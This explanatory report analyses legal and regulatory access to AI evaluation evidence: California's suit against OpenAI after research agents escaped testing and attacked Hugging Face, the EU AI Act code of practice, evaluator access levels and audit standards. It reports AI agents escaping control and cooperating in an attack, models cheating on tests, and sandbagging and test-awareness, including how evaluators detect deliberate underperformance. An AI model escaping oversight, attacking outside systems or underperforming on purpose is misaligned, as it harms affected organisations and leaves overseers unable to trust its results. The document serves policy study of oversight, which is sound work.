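On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The state is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It seeks court orders changing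 OpenAI's practices, the return of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation.

OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed attacks. In response to the suit, OpenAI said that every major AI lab faces this problem and that it had been transparent, including by publishing "detailed technical and independent reports".

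No court has ruled on a request for evidence in the case, so any account of how the state could obtain the unredacted METR report, the transcripts and the model is legal analysis, and a judge may disagree with it. Because Bonta sued in a state court, California's discovery rules apply instead of the federal ones. Both let a party demand and test its opponent's records, and subpoena people outside the case. The state served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, so it may already have some of the material.

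The state's strongest claim is to the transcripts. OpenAI's systems recorded them during a routine test, before anyone had reason to expect a lawsuit, so they are ordinary business records like the ChatGPT logs that OpenAI had to give the New York publishers. The state could also ask for the records METR never saw, from before July 7 and after July 13. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, the same figure as METR's, and OpenAI could challenge that estimate by quoting METR's own doubts about its AI readers. The state's experts would need the transcripts to defend the estimate.

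OpenAI probably also has METR's private drafts, which METR submitted on five or more occasions between August 1 and August 21. Together with OpenAI's comments, the drafts would show what the company removed and how the text changed. METR was preparing a public report and, under the published terms, was not working for OpenAI's lawyers, so the state should not have to show the exceptional circumstances needed to see a consulting expert's work.

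OpenAI's internal investigation is harder to classify. If lawyers directed parts of it, those parts may be work product. But OpenAI had to understand the incident to secure its systems, and it published its own 37-page account, so the reasoning in the Capital One case would favour the state.

### What OpenAI could object to

Trade secrets would be an obvious objection, because OpenAI has already redacted details of its training methods and the computing it gave each agent. California law protects trade secrets, but not when secrecy would help conceal fraud or cause injustice. A judge would probably not need to decide whether that exception applies, since an order limiting who can see the material would normally be enough to protect the secrets.

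The transcripts may also contain working attack methods and other companies' credentials. This is a strong reason to keep them out of public court files and to make the state's experts read them on secure computers, but not to withhold them from the state altogether. OpenAI could also object that the enormous volume of text makes disclosure too burdensome, but it has already collected the 1,300 transcripts for METR, so handing over at least those would be fairly easy.

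The request for access to the model itself would be the most contested. OpenAI could argue that the state is asking it to reactivate a dangerous system that even its own researchers cannot use. It could also argue that the case is about the company's decisions, and that emails, monitoring alerts and test plans are better evidence of those than any new experiment. This is a strong objection because, to show that OpenAI misled the public or tested its models carelessly, the state mainly needs to prove what people at the company knew and did.

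The model would become much more relevant if OpenAI argued that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The state's expert could then test whether a few simple exercises before the attack would have exposed the model's tendency to cheat and cooperate. A judge could order that the expert choose the tests and OpenAI's staff run the model on an isolated computer at the company.

If OpenAI reactivated the model for its own defence, refusing the state the same access would be hard to justify. Results from a consultant hired by OpenAI's lawyers might still be protected at first. But a California court can order disclosure of most work product, though not a lawyer's own thinking, when secrecy would unfairly prejudice the other side. The state would have a good argument for disclosure if OpenAI had used the model and the state could not.

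OpenAI may also weaken its position by relying on METR's report. So far, the company has cited "independent reports" only in a statement to the press. If it cited METR's work in court as evidence of its openness, the state could argue that the court should see what OpenAI removed.

### Keeping the records and the weights

In early August, attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve all materials relating "in any way" to the intrusion. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports the letter, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of the same size, probably the same one. Although the letter is not a court order, OpenAI would find it very hard to claim after receiving it that it had not expected lawsuits, and a company that destroys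 relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit risks penalties from the court.

OpenAI says it encrypted the research model, which suggests that the weights still exist, though they are usable only as long as someone keeps the key. If OpenAI deleted the weights, the transcripts and METR's findings would be the only evidence of how the model behaved, and the uniqueness rationale for disclosing them would be at its strongest. OpenAI would also be unable to test its own explanation of the incident.

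To repeat anything useful, an investigator would need the model's weights and the agents' whole setup, including their time and computing limits and how their computers were connected. To study the causes, the investigator would also need earlier checkpoints, which could show when in training the behaviour appeared. Keeping these files would cost a large company little. The more serious objection is that someone could steal a model with exceptional hacking skills, so OpenAI should keep it offline.

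OpenAI erased the message board on July 6. Engineers fixing a security problem naturally want to wipe the affected system, and they may not yet know that anyone will want its contents. Routinely copying systems before replacing them would have saved the messages.

### Evaluators as witnesses

Either side could subpoena METR and Redwood Research, although neither joined the investigation to give evidence in court. METR probably has its drafts, its correspondence with OpenAI and some supplementary material that OpenAI sent to the investigators' own accounts. It is unlikely to have the transcripts because it could read them only on the premises. Its confidentiality agreement would not by itself block a subpoena, but a judge could limit what it had to produce.

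Federal courts give some protection to experts whom nobody has hired for a case. A judge can quash a subpoena for an expert's study if no party requested the study and it does not describe the specific events in dispute. That protection would not fit METR well even in federal court, because OpenAI invited the investigators in and their report describes the events in dispute. METR's better argument would be that the state should get what it can from OpenAI first.

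Researchers also do not keep records the way litigation experts do. METR says it no longer remembers some of the searches it ran on its first visit and lost track of which agent wrote one quoted passage. It could not confirm another detail because the investigators added it after they had left the building. These lapses are forgivable in a report written over four hurried weeks, and METR disclosed them itself, but a lawyer questioning Cotra or Wijk under oath would still use them.

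Both sides could use METR's candour against it. OpenAI could quote METR's comments on unreliable AI readers, and the state could quote the footnote on judgment calls to suggest the report was too gentle. Evaluators who expect this may write fewer caveats, which would make their reports worse for everyone else. They may also become more reluctant to investigate, and developers more reluctant to invite them, if each visit could lead to months of legal work.

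The evaluator and the developer could avoid some of this by agreeing on terms before the work begins. Their contract could require each to warn the other about a subpoena, say who pays the legal costs, and require the developer to keep every file the evaluator used. The evaluator could keep a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from its contents. If a court later ordered the developer to produce a transcript, the evaluator could use the fingerprint to confirm that it was the one its staff had read, without having kept a copy.

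## The European Union's code of practice: access and reporting under a regulator

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can demand access to AI models without a judge's order, which California will need to test OpenAI's model if the company objects. The Commission gained this power on August 2, 2026, and exercises it through its AI Office.

The regulator's power comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act places its heaviest duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations carries this risk. Companies must evaluate such models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

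A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Companies that do not sign it must show compliance another way. The code's Safety and Security chapter contains the rules on outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints the chapter with a statement from its drafters, independent experts appointed by the Commission, who assumed that it would concern only about 5 to 15 companies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code.

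### When a company must use outside evaluators

Mandatory outside testing was arguably the most disputed proposal during the drafting, according to interface, a European think tank that defended it against growing industry opposition. The final text requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model before its release, in addition to running their own tests. Every signatory must consider the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, along with any other systemic risk it identifies.

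A company can skip the outside tests if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that it has already assessed or that was on the market before the code came out. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of nothing else that would materially raise the risk. This exemption could often cover a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but almost never a new flagship model.

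A company is also excused if it searches for qualified evaluators and cannot appoint any. It must start searching early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must treat the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is easier to abuse, because a company could offer terms that evaluators may well refuse, such as four days' access under a strict confidentiality agreement. However, the company must justify the exception in its report to the AI Office, which could ask what terms it offered.

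Evaluators count as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reach their conclusions free from its control. The drafters did not say how much dependence is too much, for example whether accepting free use of a developer's models, as METR does, would be. In June 2026 the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on this subject (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026).

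### What evaluators can expect from the company

Signatories must give outside evaluators "adequate" access, information, time and other resources. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's chain of thought, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should receive relevant information about the training data, the system prompt and the results of earlier tests, along with help from the company's engineers and enough computing power to repeat runs.

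The drafters gave at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. That is more than four times as long as Apollo Research and the UK institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues at one point describe the period as a requirement, but under the code's wording a company could argue that a shorter test was adequate. They also note that a longer test leaves more time for the model to change before release.

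The company may not store or analyze the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. This protects the tests, since a company that kept the questions could train its next model on them.

For as long as a model is on the market, signatories must give "an adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the chain of thought of both. Signatories must also publish the criteria by which they choose these evaluators. Access to the version with the fewest safeguards lets a second evaluator run an equivalent test even when the pre-release version is no longer available, because the evaluator is not limited to the filtered version that customers use.

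However, signatories do not have to keep the checkpoint that the first evaluators tested. They have to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and the results for at least 10 years. The code of practice also requires evaluations to be reproducible, and suggests that companies show this by having third parties repeat them or by giving the AI Office the data, the evaluation code and a description of the test environment. Anyone using those files to repeat an evaluation would still need the model.

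### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper because nobody had defined what "adequate" or "appropriate" access meant in practice. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed.

Three terms borrowed from software testing describe an evaluator's access to a model. With "black-box" access, the evaluator can only send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes including its chain of thought. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and the ability to fine-tune it, or train it further on the evaluator's own examples. "White-box" access lets the evaluator examine and change the model's internal activity directly.

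The information can cover the training data, the company's deployment plans, its own tests or its safeguards. For each subject, the paper describes minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure. For example, the company could state only that its own tests found nothing contradictory, or it could share full reports and transcripts.

They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and match each one to a standard that the code's drafters used to define "appropriate".

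| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Prompts and answers, chain of thought, several checkpoints, a version without safeguards | Also fine-tuning and word probabilities | Also full access to internal activity and free choice of training method |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, how well the safeguards work | Also detailed test methods and deployment settings | Also the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
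| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

They see AL1 as the minimum for advanced models under the code, suitable for minor updates or models with low systemic risk. AL2 would suit a large jump in ability, and they think companies could offer it today with little risk to their secrets. They reserve AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the outside tests. A company could also mix levels, for instance by giving deep access to the model but little information about its training.

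The weakest part of this scheme is the match between AL3 and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues put white-box access at AL3 because no outside evaluator had yet tried it on a model whose developer keeps the weights private. But the drafters defined "state of the art" by the forefront of research, not by what companies have so far agreed to, and researchers already use white-box methods on models that anyone can download. The drafters also listed a model's internal activity among the things evaluators should get where appropriate. The AI Office could therefore reasonably expect more than AL2 for the riskiest models. Charnock and colleagues accept that the code is open to interpretation and expect their levels to need updating.

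### One question at three levels

Suppose an evaluator gives a new model 100 hacking exercises and it solves only 12, though its predecessor solved 30. The evaluator wants to know whether 12 is the model's real limit or whether the model recognized the test and held back, which researchers call "sandbagging".

At AL1 the evaluator can use the version without safeguards, which largely rules out the possibility that the model was refusing to help. She can look for signs of deliberate failure in the chain of thought, and she can rewrite the exercises to look like a customer's ordinary work and compare the scores. If the model now solves 20 of 100, the 8-point gap could easily be luck, since its standard error is about 5 points. With 500 independent runs of each kind, the standard error would fall to about 2.3 points, and the same gap would be convincing. This is one reason evaluators need time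 and computing power. But if the scores stay the same, she cannot tell whether the model is weak or recognized both versions as tests.

At AL2 she can fine-tune the model on a few dozen solved exercises and test it on others. If its score jumps to 40, it probably had most of that skill already, because so few examples are unlikely to teach the skill. She should give an older, weaker model the same training to check this.

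She can also use the word probabilities to look for knowledge that rarely shows in the answers. If a working command is 20 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 63%, it will write the whole command in about 1 of 10,000 runs (0.63^20). At AL1 she would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once, while at AL2 she can calculate the probability from a single pass. If the older model's probability is 1 in a billion, the new one has learned much more than its score suggests. But this method works only for solutions she already has, and it does not explain why the model failed to use that knowledge.

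At AL3, the evaluator can look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model treats a prompt as a test, suppress it, and run the exercises again. A much higher score would be the best evidence yet that the model had been holding back. She can also read the company's full internal reports to see whether its own staff got better results. However, the pattern may respond to formal wording rather than to tests, and failing to find one would not prove that the model was performing at its best.

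Other evaluators could repeat her AL1 tests after release because signatories must give them the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter does not guarantee them the ability to fine-tune the model or see its internal activity. The duplicability rationale therefore applies to her AL1 results but much less to the results that would best answer her question.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

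Signatories must include any available reports from outside evaluators in the Model Report, the safety and security document they write for the AI Office. They must respect existing confidentiality obligations and let the evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings". This protects an evaluator from having its report published against its wishes, but it does not clearly entitle the evaluator to publish over the company's objection. A company could argue that the code even allows it a right to approve publication, since that right would restrict what the evaluator publishes and not what the evaluator concludes.

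The rules on testing after release are much stronger. Companies may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing what they find. A company can use its procedure for reporting vulnerabilities to delay or block publication for no more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

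The publication rights are therefore weakest for the tests that are hardest to repeat. If a company suppresses a finding about a model on sale, another evaluator may make the same discovery, but a finding about an early checkpoint may be lost for good. Evaluators who work before release tend to see more trade secrets, which justifies more redaction but not letting a company withhold the evaluators' conclusions indefinitely. A time limit like the one for released models would fix this.

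### Researchers whom nobody invited

Researchers with ordinary accounts find many faults in AI models by searching for them. Their methods, such as trying to get past safeguards, often violate companies' terms of service, so they may lose their accounts or be sued.

In March 2024 a large group of researchers published an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor" with legal and technical protections. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report faults responsibly. They would also protect these researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting an independent body review suspensions. The idea came from computer security, where many companies already promise not to sue people who report vulnerabilities responsibly.

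The code's ban on legal and technical retaliation covers both parts. It applies as long as the evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public, threaten anyone with their findings or ignore the company's disclosure procedure. But the ban appears in the provision on evaluators to whom the company has given access, and the most natural reading is that it protects only them. A graduate student with a paid account would have to argue that she also counts as an independent external evaluator.

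Outside the code, protection for researchers depends mostly on each company's own policies. In October 2024, the US Librarian of Congress refused to exempt researchers studying bias and similar faults in generative AI from the federal law against breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their platforms, which an exemption would not change.

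Companies' best objection is that they can't tell a researcher trying to extract attack code from a criminal doing the same thing. Researchers could register beforehand, but then the company would again be choosing who may test its model. An independent body could handle registration instead, and the company would only have to check that the account was on that body's list.

In Europe, a researcher who finds a problem can now also take it to the AI Office, which has set up tools for complaints and for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

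### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

The AI Office gets far more information than anyone else outside the company.

| Document | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| The company's safety framework | Unredacted, within five business days of its approval | A summary, where necessary |
| Model Report | Unredacted by the time of release, apart from what national security law requires | A summary, where necessary |
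| Outside evaluators' reports | Any available, as far as confidentiality allows | Nothing required |
| Reports of serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing required |

A company acting in good faith can deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. The report must describe what access the outside evaluators had and why the company chose them, but the evaluators can send details of their access directly to the AI Office. The AI Office can therefore learn how a test was limited even if the published report omits this.

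The company must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show what a test looked like, but they are too few to check its scoring. If the model cheated in 10% of its runs, five random transcripts would contain no cheating 59% of the time, compared with 4% for 30 transcripts. The AI Office is entitled to ask for more samples.

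Companies have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and they do not have to mark what they took out. AI Office staff could compare the public and private versions, as METR did with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, but the code does not require them to tell anyone what they find.

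### State laws and government testers in the United States and Britain

Laws in California and New York focus on what companies tell the public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize how far third-party evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027.

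Neither law obliges a company to use an outside evaluator, so a company could comply by reporting that it used none. A single sentence like the one Anthropic wrote about METR's testing of Mythos 5 might also be enough. SB 53 is stricter than the EU code about redactions. A company that removes something must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. Much of the paperwork overlaps, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the code and SB 53.

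Governments also test models themselves. The British institute, UK AISI, said that in its first year it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the most capable ones. It argued that state-backed evaluators have the expertise to assess risks to national security. That expertise may make their work valuable, but it also makes the work harder to check, because a test that relies on secret knowledge about weapons cannot be published in full or repeated by a university.

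The British and American institutes publish some of their work. In December 2024 they released a joint report on their pre-release test of OpenAI's o1, which named the model and described the methods. The British institute has since published a report on trends across many models. The public often learns of individual tests through a few paragraphs in the developer's system card. The American institute has published detailed evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and retest. It lost no developer's goodwill by publishing those results, but it could lose future access if it published a critical report on an unreleased American model.

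The European code's drafters noted that the British institute has no regulation to enforce. Companies give it access voluntarily, and the AI Office was in the same position until August 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had not agreed to give it access to Mythos. A Commission spokesperson welcomed OpenAI's transparency and said that access to Mythos would be "ideal", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026).

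### Access on demand

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can require a company to provide its documentation and any other information needed to check whether it is complying. The request must state its legal basis and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The European Commission's *Article 91* reprints the text.

The AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92 if this information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. It must first consult the board of national representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* also states that the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and that a company can be fined for refusing access.

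The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, sets detailed rules for these tests. The Commission can ask for everything the company's own employees can see, including the weights and source code, and for the ability to inspect and change the system while the model is running. This access goes beyond AL3. The Commission can also make the company stop logging what the Commission's testers do, where this is needed to protect the evaluation.

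The rules on independence are more specific than those in the code. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the company, or with any other AI developer, over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research have agreements with several developers. These agreements would not automatically rule them out, but the Commission would have to consider them, and the company could cite them in an objection. The evaluators who know these models best are likely to have such agreements.

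If the Commission moves towards a fine, the company becomes the one seeking access to someone else's test results. It has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and receives every document mentioned in them, with other people's business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole unredacted file, except the Commission's internal documents, but may not show it to the company. These rights, which the public does not have, also make the ban on logging fairer, because the company can run the same prompts on its own model if the findings describe them.

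### Enforcement by December 2026

The Commission began with formal requests for information, which its AI Office first sent in late August (the 24th according to Mätzler, the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). One set covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their training data. The Commission did not publish the list of recipients.

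The AI Office may not have enough staff to do much testing of its own. Days before its new powers began, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people. The code's drafters had said the AI safety unit should grow to 100. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has not announced any compulsory test under Article 92.

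In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the incidents in which their agents broke into other organizations' systems had affected anyone in the EU, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, though this could slip to January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and this was still its position on December 6 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

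Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market, and it contains exemptions for research. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

This reading is awkward because a company has to assess a model's risks before anything goes wrong, so it would need to know in advance which of its experiments would escape. The Commission could argue instead that OpenAI failed to assess the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells and which also took part in the attack. That claim would have a stronger legal basis, but nearly all the agents ran on the research model that OpenAI has since withdrawn.

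The Commission would learn most from testing the research model. But a demand for access to that model is also the most likely to end up in court, because OpenAI never put it on the market.

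## Proposed standards for auditors' access and for reports that can be shared

The European code calls for companies to give "adequate" access without defining the term, and the California and New York laws do not require an outside evaluator. Evaluators, developers and governments have therefore been writing voluntary standards. Some cover what evaluators should be able to see, and others cover what their reports should disclose to everyone else.

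Brundage and colleagues cover both auditors' access and shareable reports in their January 2026 proposal for auditing the leading AI companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the nonprofit he cofounded is trying to make such audits "effective and universal". His coauthors on the proposal include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions, so some of them could expect more work if companies adopted it.

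### Four levels of assurance

Financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, depending on how much they checked and how much they took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how far a reader can rely on an auditor's conclusion, ideally about the whole company. The similarly named AL1 to AL3, which Charnock and colleagues proposed for the European code, describe an evaluator's access.

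| | Time | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its chain of thought, written statements from the company | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
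| AAL-2 | Months | Also some of the model's internal activity, logs, safety documents, past incidents | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | Everything, including all models and internal messages about safety | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
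| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware and unannounced site visits | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them. Some recent evaluations already reach this level, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports could count as early audits, though METR does not call them that. The proposal treats AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI generally, but warns that its conclusions go out of date quickly and reveal little about the company as a whole.

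An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She reruns a sample of the company's tests, interviews staff in several departments and compares release checklists with what people did. She also checks that the model she studied is the one customers use, for example by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' answers. That check would have revealed the difference between the Claude Opus 4 snapshot that Apollo tested and the version Anthropic released, but not how the released version behaved in Apollo's scenarios.

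Sampling limits what an auditor can find. Suppose a company made 200 exceptions to its safety rules in a year, and four of them were reckless. If she reads 30 at random, she will miss all four about 52% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, she would have to read 105. These figures assume that the company listed all 200 exceptions, and at AAL-2 the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving her.

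AAL-3 is meant to catch most deliberate concealment. One method is compute accounting, in which the auditor adds up how the company used its chips and looks for chip time that no declared project explains. Someone other than the company would also have to pay the auditors. At AAL-4, several independently chosen teams would test the monitoring equipment itself. The authors think governments might one day need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and they recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

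The levels apply to whole companies rather than individual models because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the danger the company poses. The authors call this an abstraction error. A company may have strict controls on its main product and weak ones on an internal research model, or a secure website and poorly guarded model weights. An audit of only the products on sale would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

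A single number cannot describe every arrangement, though. METR has employee-like access at Anthropic but cannot see the model architecture or customer data, so its access falls somewhere between AAL-2 and AAL-3. In such a case, a company could advertise the higher number. A list of what the auditor asked for and did not get would be harder to misuse.

Under the proposal, each audit conclusion would also name the model version and safeguards it depends on, and would lapse or go back for review when the company made a material change. Nobody has agreed on what counts as material, and AI companies change their systems far more often than aircraft makers do. If the threshold is too low, a certificate might last only a few days.

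### Who gets the full report

The full audit report would describe the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning and the recommended fixes. It would also list what the auditor left out and why, including cases where the company refused access.

The authors suggest giving the full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, a lightly redacted version to other employees and relevant government bodies, and a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions to the public. The company could write the summary, but the auditor would have to attest that it was fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions until a standards body could take over.

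The attestation would have been useful in August 2026, when Anthropic gave the public a more reassuring account of its research speed-up than it gave METR. An auditor would have had to decide before publication whether the public wording was fair. Instead, readers learned of METR's objection in November. But an attestation is only a yes or a no, while METR's published reviews explain its disagreements in much more detail.

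Companies could correct factual errors in a draft and respond to the preliminary findings, and the auditor would keep their responses on file. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, much as a judge may draw an adverse inference when a party destroys evidence. This would give auditors some leverage that METR lacks.

Since the public would see only a summary, someone else has to check the auditors. One proposal is for a nonprofit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would accredit AI auditors and inspect their work, and could have a second auditor redo an audit with equivalent access. This would answer the objection that nobody inspects METR's files.

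They also say that another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to reproduce the key steps, except those that rely on techniques unique to the first auditor. Detail in the unredacted report therefore matters most when the company later deletes the checkpoint.

### What evaluators and developers each ask for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organizations, planned to release its first standard, AEF-1, at its public launch. AEF-1 sets out how evaluators should work with developers. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published an account of how it applies it.

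SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one customers will get, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It tells readers which versions it had and for how long, and says so if its access was inadequate. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs and discloses whether it has done so, but never accepts payment that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and writes its own public reports. A developer can flag confidential business information for removal but cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. Like METR, SecureBio says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

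The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the same relationship from the viewpoint of the forum's members, who are developers. They use outside assessors to confirm their own tests, challenge those tests with different methods, or supply missing expertise. The developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors. Assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary", and must show that they can protect secrets before they receive any.

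AEF-1 and the Frontier Model Forum's document both say that evaluators need independent judgment and that secrets need protection, but they differ on who decides how much access is enough. Under AEF-1, an evaluator who thinks the access was too limited tells the public. The Frontier Model Forum wanted clearer guidelines on access but listed ways of sharing findings as future work.

Comments on replication from the forum, the companies' own organization, weaken the duplicability rationale. Assessors usually rerun only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. The forum accepts that outsiders often cannot replicate results, because they may need a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which it admits is "often difficult to achieve". It still considers replication valuable because reruns often reveal errors in the original test,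 or scores that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt.

Outsiders can sometimes review an experiment instead of repeating it. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a criminal might achieve. Few outsiders have the computing power to do this, so OpenAI showed its methods and results to outside reviewers over several weeks, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others, so readers could see where it disagreed with the reviewers.

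That November 2025 post also includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with evaluators, which gave the company much more control than AEF-1 would. Evaluators had to get written approval before publishing. Anything they produced with an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information, and so did the terms of the contract. Evaluators could therefore need permission to disclose the approval requirement itself, which conflicts with AEF-1's requirement to disclose limits on publication.

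An excerpt from what appears to be another agreement had looser terms. Most information stopped being confidential after two years, unless it was a trade secret, and researchers could publish noncommercial findings about publicly released versions of OpenAI's models. This exemption didn't cover snapshots that were never released, so the strictest terms applied to tests that nobody else could repeat. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements are better for evaluators.

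An evaluator's standard does not bind the developer. SecureBio started at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish. If Anthropic withheld approval, SecureBio could not follow both its contract and its own rule against hiding unfavourable findings. SecureBio could avoid this conflict by refusing contracts incompatible with AEF-1, but a company could then hire a less strict evaluator.

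### OpenAI's advice on testing

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is mostly about making test results meaningful. OpenAI asks evaluators to state the claim they are testing, which may be about the most a model can do, how well its safeguards hold up, or how it compares with other models. Each kind of claim calls for a different harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions.

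Two evaluators can get very different scores from the same model if they use different harnesses or budgets. In one set of hacking tests, the UK institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. OpenAI says evaluators should call such a result a lower bound, as Anthropic did with one test of an early Mythos Preview.

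Evaluators should also report the expected cost of each success when they can, because a low success rate can be falsely reassuring. If an attack works in only 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $30, a success costs $1,500 on average, which many criminals could afford.

Reports should describe how the evaluator looked for cheating, refusals, broken tasks and answers the model had already seen in training. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from cheating. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the control runs. A reader who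 saw only the scores would be too confident that the model does not underperform on purpose.

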